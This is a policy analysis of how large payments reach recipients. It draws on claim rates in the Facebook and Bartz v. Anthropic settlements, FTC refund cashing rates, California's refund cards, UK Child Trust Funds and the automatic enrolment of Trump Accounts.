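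The claim rate in the Illinois case was three times as high as in the later settlement. The Illinois campaign had direct emails, reminders and the exit button. The later settlement went back 15 years, so its class included many people who had stopped using Facebook and would not see a notice there. An unfamiliar sender lowers the response to most settlement emails, but it can't explain this difference, because both cases involved the same company and used notices inside its app.

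The size of the payment probably helped in Illinois too, but less than the final figures suggest. Claimants didn't know the exact sum when they filed, because it depended on how many others claimed. The claim rate was 22%, and if every member of the class had claimed, the $345 payment would have been about $76. If all 253 million people in the later settlement's audience had claimed, the fund would have paid each of them less than $3, even before fees were deducted.

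### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement has already taken $1.5 billion from an AI company for distribution to a large group. The money is compensation for piracy, not a share of profits, but the administrator has still had to find and pay the recipients.

Three authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that the piracy was not. The class action covered only the piracy, and class members can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce.

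The class covered only books on a fixed works list. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million files, but the list had 482,460 books. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* summarises the official explanation for the difference. About 3 million files were duplicates. Another 2.5 million were not in English, and most of those had no US copyright registration. Many of the remaining 1.5 million English works were unregistered or registered too late.

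To qualify for the settlement, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the identifiers came mostly from the text of the downloaded files, the libraries' own data and the copyright registrations. These rules gave the administrator an unusually good list, but it included only about one in eight of the distinct books that Anthropic had downloaded. Owners of the other books got no money, though they can still sue. Some authors lost out because their publisher had failed to register the book, and Macmillan has offered to make up the loss for its authors.

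Anyone who owned the right to reproduce a listed book could claim, which usually meant both the author and the publisher. Each book gets an equal share of the fund. *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, a writers' association, explains how the owners divide that share. For trade and university press books, the author and publisher each get half by default, unless one of them points to a contract with different terms. Textbooks have no default, so the split depends on the contract. Authors who own all the rights, including most self-published authors, keep the whole share. A special master, a neutral official appointed by the court, settles disputes the owners can't resolve themselves.

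The administrator collected addresses from writers' groups, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial databases. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), notices went to 506,194 possible owners without bouncing, covering 99.5% of the listed books. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 books, or 91.3% of the list.

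Many of the claims came late. On 19 March, 11 days before the deadline, the authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, reported in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) that owners had claimed just over 54% of the books, and that they still expected claims from some of the largest class members. Owners then claimed about 180,000 more books. If claims had stopped at 54%, each claimed book would have received roughly $5,300, compared with the final figure of a little over $3,000.

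Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, also cut the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million. The lawyers had first asked for $300 million, and the difference is about $450 per claimed book. The administrator will normally pay any leftover money to class members in a further round.

### Payments in late 2026

The first payment is $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total. The rest depends on Anthropic's final payment of $450 million plus interest, which became due within 30 days of the company going public in November. Hershberger (2026), in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*, reported in September that the lawyers expected to pay between 1 and 15 November, and only for books whose owners agreed on how to split the money.

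That condition caused trouble when notices sent around the start of September showed each claimant what the others had claimed, and some publishers had claimed 100% of a book by mistake. The Authors Guild reported that publishers were correcting these errors by the middle of the month. Claimants got 60 days instead of 30 to resolve disagreements, and the first payments moved to the week of 23 November.

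Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported on 28 November that the money had started to arrive. Faisal's figure of nearly 450,000 books in the first round must be too high, because owners claimed fewer books than that in total, and disputed books will be paid in later rounds, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

### Why so many authors claimed

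| | Facebook, Illinois | Facebook, user privacy | *Bartz v. Anthropic* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | $650 million | $725 million | $1.5 billion |
| Class | Illinois users with a stored face template | 250–280 million US users | Owners of 482,460 books |
| Claims | At most 1.9 million | 17.8 million | 440,490 books |
| Claim rate | About 22% | 6–7% | 91.3% of books |
| Payment per claim | At least $345 | About $27 (estimate) | Just over $3,000 per book, shared by its owners |

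The 91.3% is a share of books, whereas the consumer rates are shares of people. A large publisher can claim thousands of titles and has staff to collect money it is owed. The surge at the deadline could reflect a few large owners filing late, though many individual authors may also have waited. The share of authors who claimed could be much lower than 91.3%, but the published figures don't show whether it was.

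Authors also had better reasons to claim than the average consumer. The notice named a particular book, the likely payment was thousands of dollars, and a search tool on the website showed whether the book was on the list. Newspapers covered the case heavily, and writers' associations explained the form, held a webinar and answered questions. The associations' support was similar to the personal help that tripled food assistance enrolment in Pennsylvania.

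The notices still did not work for everyone. One class member, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, asked to leave the settlement almost five months after the deadline, although the administrator had sent three notices to his correct address. An author in Mexico told the court that she could not understand the notice and had not been given a Spanish translation. She had heard about the settlement from a friend.

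A payment to the whole public could use similar reminders, a search tool and plain notices, but it would have no equivalent of the publishers and would probably be too small for most people to seek advice about. If people had to file a claim form, the results would probably be closer to those of the Facebook privacy settlement, where nearly everyone in the audience was notified and about one person in 15 claimed.

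## Payments that are sent but never collected

A payer with good records can skip the claim form, but it still has to get the money to people. In the class action settlements that paid members directly, recipients cashed only 55% of the cheques. The FTC also pays refunds, and its yearly reports give the number of people who cashed a payment in each case.

### The FTC's refunds

When the FTC wins or settles a case against a company that misled its customers, it tries to return the money to them. If the company can supply a reliable customer list, the agency posts cheques or sends electronic payments without asking anyone to apply. It did this in 26 cases in 2024. The FTC reported that, by the end of that year, 59% of the people it had paid this way had cashed their payment. In the 17 cases where it finished a first round of payments during 2024, the average share who cashed theirs was 81%.

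Part of the gap exists because many payments went out late in the year and people were still cashing them when the FTC counted. Across all 33 cases with a first payment in 2024, including a few where people had to apply, 74% of people paid in the first half of the year had cashed their payments by December, compared with 61% of those paid in the second half. The agency expects the 59% cashing rate to eventually pass 70%.

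The difference probably also depends on how the rates are averaged. The 59% is a share of people, so the largest cases dominate it. One refund went to 1.8 million customers of a cash advance app called Brigit, about two-fifths of everyone sent a first payment that year. The 81% appears to be an average of the rates in each case, which gives a case with 300 recipients the same weight as one with 300,000. In the 25 cases that the FTC closed for good in 2024, the rates average 71%, but only 66% of the 1.77 million people ever cashed a payment. The 66% is the better guide for a payment to a whole population.

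When the FTC has no reliable list of eligible people, they must apply, and those who do are more likely to cash the payment. The FTC (2018) reports that in the year to June 2018, 95% of successful claimants cashed their cheques, compared with 67% of people paid from company lists. But the agency usually hears from only 5% to 50% of potential claimants. Even if half applied and 95% of them cashed their cheques, fewer than half of eligible people would get any money.

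In the closed cases, consumers received 91% of the $164 million in the funds, although a third of the people sent a payment collected nothing. In the case against Vast Tech, the 38% of recipients who cashed a cheque received 96% of the fund. This happens because the FTC often puts uncashed money into another round of payments, which generally goes only to people who cashed the previous one, so the amount paid out rises but the share of people paid does not. Brigit's customers got a second round in May 2026, worth more than $9.8 million according to Top Class Actions (2026).

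The FTC can also use uncollected money to try again to pay the people it missed. In 2024 it did this for drivers in Amazon's Flex delivery programme who were due money from a 2021 settlement but whose cheques had expired. For the first time, it sent the money through Zelle, a service that moves money between US bank accounts. The 2,806 payments that succeeded raised the share of drivers paid from 90.3% to 92.3%, reaching about a fifth of the drivers the cheques had missed.

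### Why the money goes uncollected

Many payments go to an old address because a court case can take years and customers move in the meantime. Before each mailing, the FTC checks its list against the postal service's record of address changes, but the record covers only people who filed a notice. If a cheque comes back, or nobody cashes it in time, staff search for a newer address and send another.

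Cheques also expire. Once the expiry date passes, the payer knows which payments have failed and can try again or close the account. But someone who finds the cheque a year later gets nothing unless the payer agrees to replace it.

Some people mistake a genuine payment for junk mail or fraud. A refund often arrives without warning, from an agency the person has never dealt with, for a purchase they may have forgotten. The FTC runs a web page for each refund programme, partly so that people can check their cheque is real. In the year to June 2018, the agency sent cheques to 2.2 million people, and these pages had more than a million visits. Some visits were about other refund programmes or other questions, but the total suggests that many recipients wanted to check.

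People have less reason to make that effort, or to go to a bank, when the sum is small. In one 2017 mailing, the FTC sent 53,240 people $10 each, and they cashed 42% of the money. In another case from the same year's report, where the typical cheque was $526, recipients cashed 83% of the money. The pattern across the other cases is uneven but broadly agrees with the evidence from settlements, where people cashed small cheques much less often.

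Electronic payment avoids lost and forgotten cheques, but the payer needs current bank details instead of a current address. People who have changed banks or have no account can miss the payment even though the government knows who they are. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the US Treasury to stop issuing paper cheques by the end of that September, where the law allowed, with exceptions for people who cannot use banks or electronic payments.

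### California's refund cards

Some of the money California sent taxpayers in 2022 to help with inflation went uncollected. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of Californians haven’t touched their Middle Class Tax Refunds* (2024) reports that the state used tax records to identify recipients and paid $9.2 billion to 16.8 million taxpayers. Only 7.2 million had signed up for direct deposit, and they received an average of $555. The other 9.6 million were supposed to get a prepaid debit card by post, with an average of $542 on it.

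People paid by deposit had to do nothing more, but people sent a card had to receive it, recognize it as genuine, activate it and then spend the money. By April 2024, more than a year after most of the cards went out, 624,000 people had never activated theirs, and more than half of the cards still had money on them.

California's inflation relief debit cards expired on 30 April 2026, and reports from that spring disagree about how much money was left on them. A week before the deadline, Sierra and Koury (2026), in *CA inflation relief cards expire April 30*, put it at roughly $600 million on about five million cards. ABC30's *Millions of Californians still have money on inflation relief debit cards* gives $260 million on 4.5 million cards, and about 960,000 cards never activated. ABC30's numbers are hard to reconcile, because 960,000 untouched cards at the average of $542 would hold about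 $520 million by themselves. The number of cards never activated should also fall over time, not rise from 624,000 to 960,000, so the two counts must cover different things.

By either total, between 5% and 12% of the $5.2 billion that the state put on cards was still unspent near the end. Much of it may have been small remainders, which are hard to spend because few purchases match the last few dollars exactly. But Sierra and Koury describe viewers who could not get money off their cards or had never received one, and more than 150 such cases that the state's contractor, Money Network, had not resolved. According to the California Franchise Tax Board's *Help with the Middle Class Tax Refund*, cardholders lost their right to the money when the cards expired, and the balances went back to the state.

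### Child Trust Funds

California's taxpayers had about three and a half years to collect. In one United Kingdom scheme, the gap between giving the money and collecting it was 18 years.

A Child Trust Fund is a tax-free savings account for a child born between 1 September 2002 and 2 January 2011. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023) describes how the accounts were opened. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax office, found the children through Child Benefit, a payment their parents already received. It sent each family a voucher to open an account with a bank or another approved provider. If the parents did not use it within 12 months, HMRC opened an account for the child.

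HMRC opened 1.7 million accounts this way, or 28% of the total. Children from low-income families held 36% of all accounts but just over half of those HMRC opened, so a scheme that relied on parents to act would have left out poorer children most often. The government paid more than £2 billion into 6.3 million accounts. Most children got about £250 at the start, and those from low-income families got about £500.

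The oldest children turned 18 in September 2020, when they could withdraw the money or move it into an adult savings account.

| Position in April | Accounts matured since 2020 | Still unclaimed | Share unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 320,000 | 145,000 | 45% |
| 2025 | 3,043,000 | 758,000 | 25% |
| 2026 | 3,784,000 | 827,000 | 22% |

The 2025 numbers come from HMRC's *Commentary for Annual savings statistics* (2025). *How to find a Child Trust Fund* (Yurday, 2026) gives the numbers HMRC published in September 2026. The unclaimed share has fallen because the older groups have had longer to collect, much as the FTC's cashing rates rise with time. The number of unclaimed accounts has grown because several hundred thousand more people turn 18 each year.

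Some accounts stay unclaimed even when their owners have had longer to collect the money. Parallel Parliament's *Child Trust Fund* (2025) reproduces a ministerial answer of December 2025 that divides the unclaimed accounts by age. Combined with HMRC's totals, the answer implies that 42% of the accounts that matured in the year to April 2025 were unclaimed at the end of that year, as were 20% of those that had matured earlier.

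The same answer gives the unclaimed money in April 2025 as about £1.5 billion, with £602 million in the newer accounts and £899 million in the older ones. In June 2026, HM Treasury's *Government steps up drive to reconnect young people with £1.6bn* (2026) gave a higher total, based on an average of £2,200 per account. The Treasury may have mistakenly used the average for all open accounts, which HMRC put at £2,242 in 2025, instead of the average for unclaimed accounts, which was £1,980. For April 2026, Yurday gives an average of £2,310, which would make the total £1.9 billion. If this too is the average for all open accounts, and unclaimed accounts are smaller by the same proportion as in 2025, the total is nearer £1.7 billion.

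The unclaimed total is also an imperfect measure of who has the money. HMRC counts an account as dealt with if the owner claimed it or if the provider automatically moved it into an adult savings account (an ISA). The consumer group Which? explains that some providers do this when they hear nothing from the owner. Some of the 2,958,000 accounts outside the unclaimed total in 2026 may therefore belong to people who do not know they exist. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister said in November 2025 that HMRC could not separate out the accounts that it had opened itself and a provider had then transferred. The Treasury also points out that some owners of unclaimed accounts know about their money and have chosen to leave it invested.

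### How people lose an account

Families could lose track of a Child Trust Fund over its 18 years. Which? reports that providers could not match some accounts to their owners because families had moved house and children had changed their names. Providers also merged or left the market, and their number fell from 74 in 2011 to 55 in 2023, so the bank a parent remembered might no longer hold the account. In a 2019 survey that the National Audit Office cites, one in six parents of children aged 8 to 16 had not heard of the scheme.

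Children whose accounts HMRC opened seem the most likely to leave them unclaimed, since nobody in the family chose a provider or used the voucher. This is untested, because HMRC's figures for unclaimed accounts do not show who opened them. If it is true, automatic opening helped poorer children most at first, but more of them then left the money uncollected.

HMRC now writes to some 21-year-olds to tell them who holds their account. It chose that age because many 21-year-olds have jobs or student loans, which give HMRC a more recent address. Anyone aged 16 or over can also ask HMRC to find their provider by entering a National Insurance number, the UK's number for tax and benefits, and the answer usually comes by post within three weeks. The service is free, but some firms charge for the same search. Yurday reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates these firms, has seen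 people pay £400.

Some families know where the account is but can't withdraw the money. When an account holder turns 18 and lacks the mental capacity to manage money, a parent generally has to apply to a court for authority over the account. The government estimates that this affects between 63,000 and 126,000 young people. It waived the court fee in some cases from December 2020, and some providers began to release up to £5,000 without a court order, at their own risk. In February 2023 ministers decided against a simpler legal route. They reversed that decision in November 2026 and announced a law that would let families apply directly to the provider (Ministry of Justice, *Child Trust Fund injustice to end under Government plans*, 2026).

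The first owners turned 18 more than six years before that announcement. The same cases will arise in any scheme that locks money in children's accounts, and its designers can set rules for them before the first account matures.

### When the payment is too small to send

Sending a payment costs money whether or not anyone collects it. Suppose a fund of W dollars goes in equal shares to N people, and each payment costs c dollars to send. The total cost is cN, so

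share of the fund lost to cost = cN / W

Each person's share before costs is W/N, so this is the same as the cost of one payment divided by its size.

A fund of $10 billion shared among the world's eight billion people comes to $1.25 each. If each transfer costs 50 cents, sending the money takes $4 billion, or 40% of the fund, and leaves each person with 75 cents. Posting cheques would cost about three times the whole fund. In the cases it closed in 2024, the FTC spent $6.7 million, including all administration, to send payments to 1.77 million people. The cost was about $3.80 per person, and at that rate paying eight billion people would cost about $30 billion.

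Uncollected payments raise the cost per successful payment. The FTC's cost was $3.80 for each person sent money, or $5.79 for each person who cashed the payment. This was affordable because those who collected received an average of $127.58.

Paying less often reduces the loss. If the fund receives W every year and pays out once every k years, each payment is k times as large but still costs c to send, so the share lost falls to cN/(kW). With the same $10 billion a year and 50-cent transfers, and no investment returns, the results are:

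| Time between payments | Payment before costs | Share lost to cost | Received by each person over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.25 | 40% | $7.50 |
| 2 years | $2.50 | 20% | $10.00 |
| 5 years | $6.25 | 8% | $11.50 |
| 10 years | $12.50 | 4% | $12.00 |

A payer can get much the same effect by keeping a running balance for each person and sending the money only when it reaches a minimum. The FTC generally won't post a cheque for less than $10. With that minimum and a transfer fee of 50 cents, the fee can't take more than 5% of a payment, but a person owed $1.25 a year would wait eight years for the first one.

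Larger payments should also raise the collection rate, since people are more likely to act on them. But addresses and phone numbers go out of date while the balance builds up, some people die before they are paid, and those who need the money soonest lose the most by waiting. Moving from yearly payments to one every five years gives each person an extra $4.00 over the decade, and waiting the full ten years adds only another 50 cents.

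## Opt-in or automatic: the evidence from children's investment accounts

When parents did not use their voucher to open a Child Trust Fund, the United Kingdom opened one for the child. In the United States, some children's accounts have required parents to apply and others have not. Maine and the federal government both required an application at first and later dropped the requirement. These schemes are a better test of opt-in and automatic enrollment than settlements and refunds, because the benefit and the recipients stayed much the same while the rule changed.

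Opt-in and automatic schemes differ in whether a child gets an account when the parent does nothing. A tick box on a form the parent is already filling in is still opt-in, because the child gets no account if the box is left blank. Most automatic schemes let parents refuse, but the child stays enrolled unless they do.

A scheme can open accounts automatically but still require people to opt in to the money. The tax writer Erb (2026) points out this distinction to parents in *Trump Accounts Are Now Automatic, But the $1,000 Isn't*.

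| Design | What the child has if the parent does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No account and no money | Maine's grant before its reform |
| Opt-in with a backstop | An account with money, after a waiting period | Child Trust Funds |
| Automatic account, opt-in money | An account without that money | The $1,000 federal deposit in Trump Accounts |
| Automatic account and money, with a right to leave | An account with money | The Oklahoma experiment |

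### Oklahoma and Maine

SEED for Oklahoma Kids is an experiment that began in 2007. Researchers drew about 2,700 newborns from the state's birth records and assigned them at random to two groups. For each child in the treatment group, Oklahoma opened an account in its college savings plan and put in $1,000. Parents didn't have to apply, and they could refuse. Families in the control group could open an account in the same plan themselves, but the experiment gave them no money.

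Participation in the treatment group was nearly 100%, according to testimony by Jin Huang of Washington University in St. Louis reported in PLANADVISER. This was expected, since the state opened all of those accounts itself. Few control families opened an account, which shows how little would have happened without the state's action.

The experiment is more informative about whether families went on to save their own money. Parents could not add to the account that held the state's $1,000, so those who wanted to save had to open a second one. More treatment families than control families opened one, but most families never did. Treatment families were also offered information and incentives to save, so the automatic account can't explain all of the difference.

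A Maine charity founded by the shoe manufacturer Harold Alfond has tried both designs. It pays $500 into a college savings account for each newborn in the state. At first parents had to sign up, and only 40% of qualified newborns were enrolled, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Trump Accounts for Newborns Are Nothing But a Diversion* (2026). The charity then began awarding the grant automatically, in 2013 according to the same source and in 2014 according to *The case for automatic enrollment in Trump Accounts* (Clancy, Huang and Sherraden, 2025).

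The 40% enrollment rate came after extensive outreach, according to WashU. Rhode Island did little better with a shorter form, on which parents only had to tick a box and about half did. Both rates are far above the 9% median claims rate for class action settlements, probably because new parents already have official forms to complete and the notice concerns their own child. Still, about half or more of the children missed free money that their parents could have claimed with little work.

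### Trump Accounts as an opt-in scheme

Trump Accounts are a kind of retirement account for children under 18 who have a Social Security number. Until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, the money must stay in funds that track US share indexes and charge no more than 0.1% a year. Families and employers may together add up to $5,000 a year. US citizens born from 2025 through 2028 can also get a one-time $1,000 deposit from the government.

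Researchers and campaigners urged the Treasury to enrol children automatically. WashU's *Opt-in enrollment could undermine Trump Accounts’ policy goals* (2025) reported that opt-in schemes have participation rates well below 60%. Nina Olson, head of the Center for Taxpayer Rights, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in January 2026 to make the same case, according to the Star-Telegram. The Aspen Institute suggested that the government open an account for any child still without one after 12 months. The institute argued that children in foster care would gain most, since they may have no parent to file for them, according to Thomson Reuters' *New initiative aims to extend Trump account benefits to foster children*.

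Under rules the IRS (2026) proposed in March, a child would get an account only if an adult chose to open one. The adult could file the one-page Form 4547 online or send it with a tax return.

By 30 July, almost four weeks after the accounts went live, the IRS had processed about 5.6 million electronic forms. The College Investor's *Treasury Will Auto-Open Trump Accounts For 68 Million Kids Starting October 1* (2026) compares this with the Treasury's estimate of 73.37 million eligible children, which gives a rate of under 8%.

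Poorer children were much less likely to be signed up. About 8.61 million of the eligible children lived in households that had no recorded income or had filed no tax return, and the IRS had processed roughly 10,000 forms for them, or 0.1%. The same figures give a rate of 8.6% for all other eligible children, more than 70 times as high. The easiest way to sign up was to send the form with a tax return, so the scheme was hardest to join for families who don't file. These families are also the most likely to miss out on the Earned Income Tax Credit.

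Bessent described the early users differently, saying in PLANADVISER's *Trump Accounts to Boost Kids’ Financial Know-How, per Bessent* that 86% of participants came from families earning less than $200,000. Most American families earn less than that, so the figure could be true even if almost none of the participants came from the poorest families.

### Reconciling 5.6 million with 7 million

*7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says* (Gore, 2026) reported the White House's higher count on 29 July, one day before the date of the 5.6 million figure.

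The 5.6 million figure is a count of forms, and the 7 million figure is a count of children. Each form has room for two children, according to Accounting Today's *Tax Strategy* (2026), so an average of 1.25 children per form would account for the whole gap. The 5.6 million figure also leaves out paper forms.

The "under 8%" rate therefore divides the number of forms by the number of children, which makes it slightly too low. Seven million children would be 9.5% of those eligible. In mid-September Bessent told a House committee that 7 to 8 million had signed up, which is 9.5% to 11%.

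Sign-ups would have kept growing, since the programme was new and the next tax season would have brought more forms, but the Treasury expected an opt-in scheme to level off "close to 50% of eligible families". That forecast fits the results from Maine and Rhode Island. It may even be optimistic, because those states dealt with parents of newborns, while most children eligible for a Trump Account are older and their parents have no birth paperwork to fill in.

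### More than 60 million accounts in October

The Treasury reversed its position with temporary regulations that took effect on 30 September, according to CBS News' *Trump Accounts will automatically be created for up to 60 million kids* (2026). The next day, the Treasury announced that it had opened accounts for more than 60 million children.

The Treasury had earlier ruled out automatic enrolment partly because federal law restricts who may see information from tax returns. According to *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (Almazora, 2026), the regulations solve this by creating a master group trust, a single legal structure that holds all the automatic accounts. Each child has a separate account within it, but the trustee invests the money as one pool and can trade without handling anyone's tax data. The Treasury acts for the child until a parent or guardian takes over.

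The list of recipients was unusually easy to draw up because eligible children must have Social Security numbers, which the government issues. Few eligible children can be missing from the list.

To claim an account, a parent or guardian downloads an app, proves their identity and relationship to the child, checks the child's details and accepts the terms (Newsroom America, *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts*, 2026). The balance then moves from the group trust into an account that the adult manages.

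Until then the account can take only some kinds of money.

| Source of money | Can it go into an unclaimed account? | What the parent must do |
|---|---|---|
| States, tribal governments and charities, giving to a whole group of children | Yes | Nothing |
| The $1,000 federal deposit | Yes, once an eligible adult has asked for it | File Form 4547 or its online equivalent |
| Family, friends and employers | No | Claim the account |

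A donor can give cash or publicly traded US shares to a group of at least 5,000 children, chosen by birth year and place. A company with a windfall could therefore pay millions of children without collecting their names or addresses.

### Why the $1,000 still needs a form

The government's deposit is harder to deliver than a billionaire's gift because of how Congress wrote the law. The law treats the $1,000 as a tax payment, which the government then refunds into the child's account, as Journal of Accountancy's *IRS proposes regulations for Trump accounts pilot program* describes. An eligible adult, usually the parent who claims the child as a dependant, must choose to receive the refund. The Treasury could open accounts by regulation, but it concluded that it could not make this choice for a family.

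Sources differ slightly on what parents must do. In its announcement, the Treasury told them to claim the account to receive the $1,000. Erb says the deposit can also go into an unclaimed account if an eligible adult has filed the form. Either way, a child whose parent does nothing gets no money from the government.

Huang had warned at the hearing that a parent might have to act once to open the account and again to get the deposit. He asked the Treasury to pay the $1,000 automatically whenever an account opens. Since the October change, parents no longer have to act to open the account, but they still have to act to get the deposit.

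By December about 1.7 million children, roughly one in four of those eligible, had received the $1,000, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). This implies that about 5 million eligible children had not received the money, some $5 billion in total. The calculation counts only deposits that had arrived in accounts an adult had claimed, so it misses any still on their way. The IRS had recorded more than 1 million requests as early as the spring tax season.

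Lack of awareness explains part of the shortfall. In a September survey by Commonwealth, a non-profit that works on household finances, 55% of eligible parents had heard of Trump Accounts, as had 65% of parents whose children qualified for the $1,000. Unless awareness has fallen since, most of those who knew about the money must not have claimed it yet.

The White House announced on 1 December that nearly 70 million accounts existed and more than 27 million held assets. Automatic enrolment had raised the share of eligible children with an account from about a tenth to nearly all, but about 43 million accounts, or three in five, were still empty.

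### What "unclaimed" means for the Dell gift

Most of the accounts that hold money got it from Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Technologies, and his wife Susan. In December 2025 they promised $6.25 billion, enough to give $250 to each of the first 25 million eligible children aged 10 or under who lived in areas with a median household income below $150,000 (Marsden 2026, *Michael Dell Says Over 90% of 25M Trump Accounts He Funded*). That income limit excludes only the richest areas.

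On 27 November 2026 Dell wrote on X that over 90% of the gift was unclaimed. The news reports that followed gave different impressions of whether the money had reached the children. Primack (2026), in *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, wrote that the donations were unclaimed because parents had not set up accounts, which suggests that the money had yet to reach the children. CBS News' *Michael Dell says over 90% of Trump Accounts he helped fund* (2026) described the accounts as already "seeded with $250", and Hong's (2026) headline, *Michael Dell put $250 in 25 million kids' Trump accounts*, also describes the money as already deposited.

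The White House totals can settle the matter. All Trump Accounts together held just over $9 billion at the start of December. Three sources account for nearly all of it:

- Dell gift, if fully paid: $6.25 billion
- federal deposits, at $1,000 for each of 1.7 million children: $1.7 billion
- contributions from family and friends: just over $1 billion

These amounts add up to about $8.95 billion. If the $250 went in only when a parent claimed the account, fewer than 2.5 million children would have it, the Dell money would come to less than $625 million, and the total would be closer to $3.3 billion. The number of funded accounts also suggests that the $250 went in without a claim, since 27 million is slightly more than the 25 million children covered by the Dell money and the 1.7 million with federal deposits combined.

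Almost all the Dell money seems to be in the children's accounts, and "unclaimed" means that no parent has taken control of the account. Some parents have thanked Dell for a $250 deposit that appeared soon after they finished claiming. The money was probably already there, and they were seeing it for the first time.

A child whose parent never claims the account loses less than headlines suggest, because the $250 stays invested. But the family can't see the money or add to it, and may miss gifts limited to "active" accounts, such as the SpaceX share. The greater risk is that the child, as a young adult, may not find an account that nobody in the family ever opened. The oldest children covered by the Dell gift will start reaching that age in about 2033.

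### How fast parents are claiming

Before the last week of November, parents were activating about 10,000 accounts a day (Compton, 2026, *Michael Dell urges parents to act as 90% of 25M Trump Accounts*). At that rate, claiming 60 million accounts would take more than 16 years, and by then most of the children would be adults.

Then parents claimed nearly a million accounts in five days, including 250,000 in a single day. Primack attributes most of the surge to the promise of SpaceX shares. Publicity clearly can move people when it offers a new reason to act and gets heavy news coverage, though a few days of claims are weak evidence of how long the effect will last.

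Primack gives three reasons why most parents had not claimed the accounts. Many have not heard of them, and the Treasury does not seem to have paid for any advertising. Some dislike that the accounts carry the president's name. The app is easier to use than older tax office systems, but it still requires many clicks, photographs and personal details.

Claims should rise in the 2027 tax season, when most large tax filing services will offer the option. This could greatly help families who file, since people who use tax software rarely miss the Earned Income Tax Credit. It won't help children whose parents don't file a return.

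### The case for automatic enrolment

The argument for enrolling everyone and letting people leave rests on four claims:

1. Many parents who would be glad of the money will not apply for it.
2. The children who miss out are mostly the poorer ones.
3. The payer can enrol children accurately without their parents' help.
4. Enrolling a child whose parents did not ask for it does little harm.

Opt-in take-up in Maine, Rhode Island and the first months of Trump Accounts supports the claim that many parents won't apply. It does not show that these parents would have welcomed the money, since some may have decided against it. In Commonwealth's survey, only 5% of eligible parents had opened an account, 38% intended to and 36% were undecided, which leaves about a fifth who presumably did not want one. Almazora points to another survey in which more than a quarter of mothers planned to opt out. Outright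 refusal is therefore common enough to matter, but it cannot explain why around 90% of eligible children had no account in September.

The tiny number of people who leave automatic schemes is weak evidence that people want to be in them, though advocates often cite it. If parents fail to sign up because they don't get round to it, they won't get round to opting out either. Surveys of what parents intend are better evidence on this point than participation rates.

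The Trump Account figures strongly support the claim about poorer children. Children whose households had no recorded income or no tax return did worse than any other measured group. The Star-Telegram reports an estimate that families in the poorest fifth would miss nearly $600 million in federal contributions, which at $1,000 per child is the contribution for almost 600,000 children. Child Trust Funds had the same pattern.

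The October enrolment showed that a government can open accounts on this scale within days if it has an existing list of numbers and a legal structure that avoids sharing tax data. Sending cash to adults is harder because the payer needs to know where to send it. A locked account delays that problem until the child grows up.

Most of the dispute is about harm.

### Objections and replies

Some parents object on principle to a government opening an investment account for their child without asking. The College Investor remarks that the account will exist whether parents wanted one or not. The intrusion is small, because an unclaimed account costs parents nothing and, unlike automatic enrolment in a workplace pension, takes none of their wages. But a scheme that relies on presumed consent should give parents a simple way to close the account, not just let them ignore it.

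Advocates of automatic enrollment can also reply that opt-in isn't neutral, because a child too young to apply misses out on money that belongs to them when a parent overlooks the application. This is a good reason to make children's accounts automatic. It doesn't apply to a dividend for adults, who can decide for themselves, but the evidence on missed claims is still relevant there.

Tax and benefit rules can make Trump accounts a nuisance for their owners. According to Equitable Growth's *Federal policymakers can ensure Trump accounts do not exacerbate inequality*, the government taxes withdrawals as income after the owner turns 18 and usually adds a 10% charge before age 59½. On a $250 balance the charge is $25, so the young person is still better off than with no account.

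A balance could also reduce means-tested help. The US formula for student aid generally expects students to spend 20% of their own savings each year, so a Trump Account balance of $250 would cut a student's aid by at most $50 a year. Fixed asset limits are more worrying. Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled and older people with little money, has long barred single people with more than $2,000 in countable assets. If $1,000 invested at birth grew by 5% a year, it would reach about $2,400 by the age of 18. Whether anyone would lose their benefit as a result depends on how the programme treats the account. The simplest remedy is for lawmakers to exempt these balances before the first owners grow up. Under opt-in, a careful parent of a disabled child could choose not to open an account.

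People also forget accounts they never asked for, but this problem has to be very large before opt-in does better. If an opt-in scheme reached the Treasury's ceiling of 50% take-up and every child in it later collected, an automatic scheme would do as well if half of its children collected. Only 22% of matured Child Trust Funds were unclaimed in April 2026. Some of the other 78% were transferred automatically rather than collected, but the true collection rate would have to be far lower than 78% to fall below half.

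The tax office opened 28% of all Child Trust Funds. If it also opened 28% of those that matured, and every unclaimed account was one it had opened, then about four in five of its matured accounts would be unclaimed and one child in five would have collected the money. Even in this extreme case, those children did better than they would have under a pure opt-in rule, which would have given them nothing.

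In the Oklahoma experiment, automatic enrolment did not discourage families from saving, and more of them opened accounts of their own than in the control group. This is the best evidence against the argument, made by some supporters of opt-in, that parents who choose an account will take an interest in it and save more. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because those families also received extra incentives. More than 3 million friends and relatives have contributed over $1 billion to Trump Accounts, about $300 each, but this can't settle the question because the families had chosen to sign up or claim, and such families probably save more anyway.

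Automatic enrolment can also make a scheme look more successful than it is, because an official can truthfully say that nearly every child has an account even if most of the accounts are empty. This is a reporting problem, and officials can easily fix it by publishing the number of accounts with money in them and the number that families have claimed, as the White House began to do in December.

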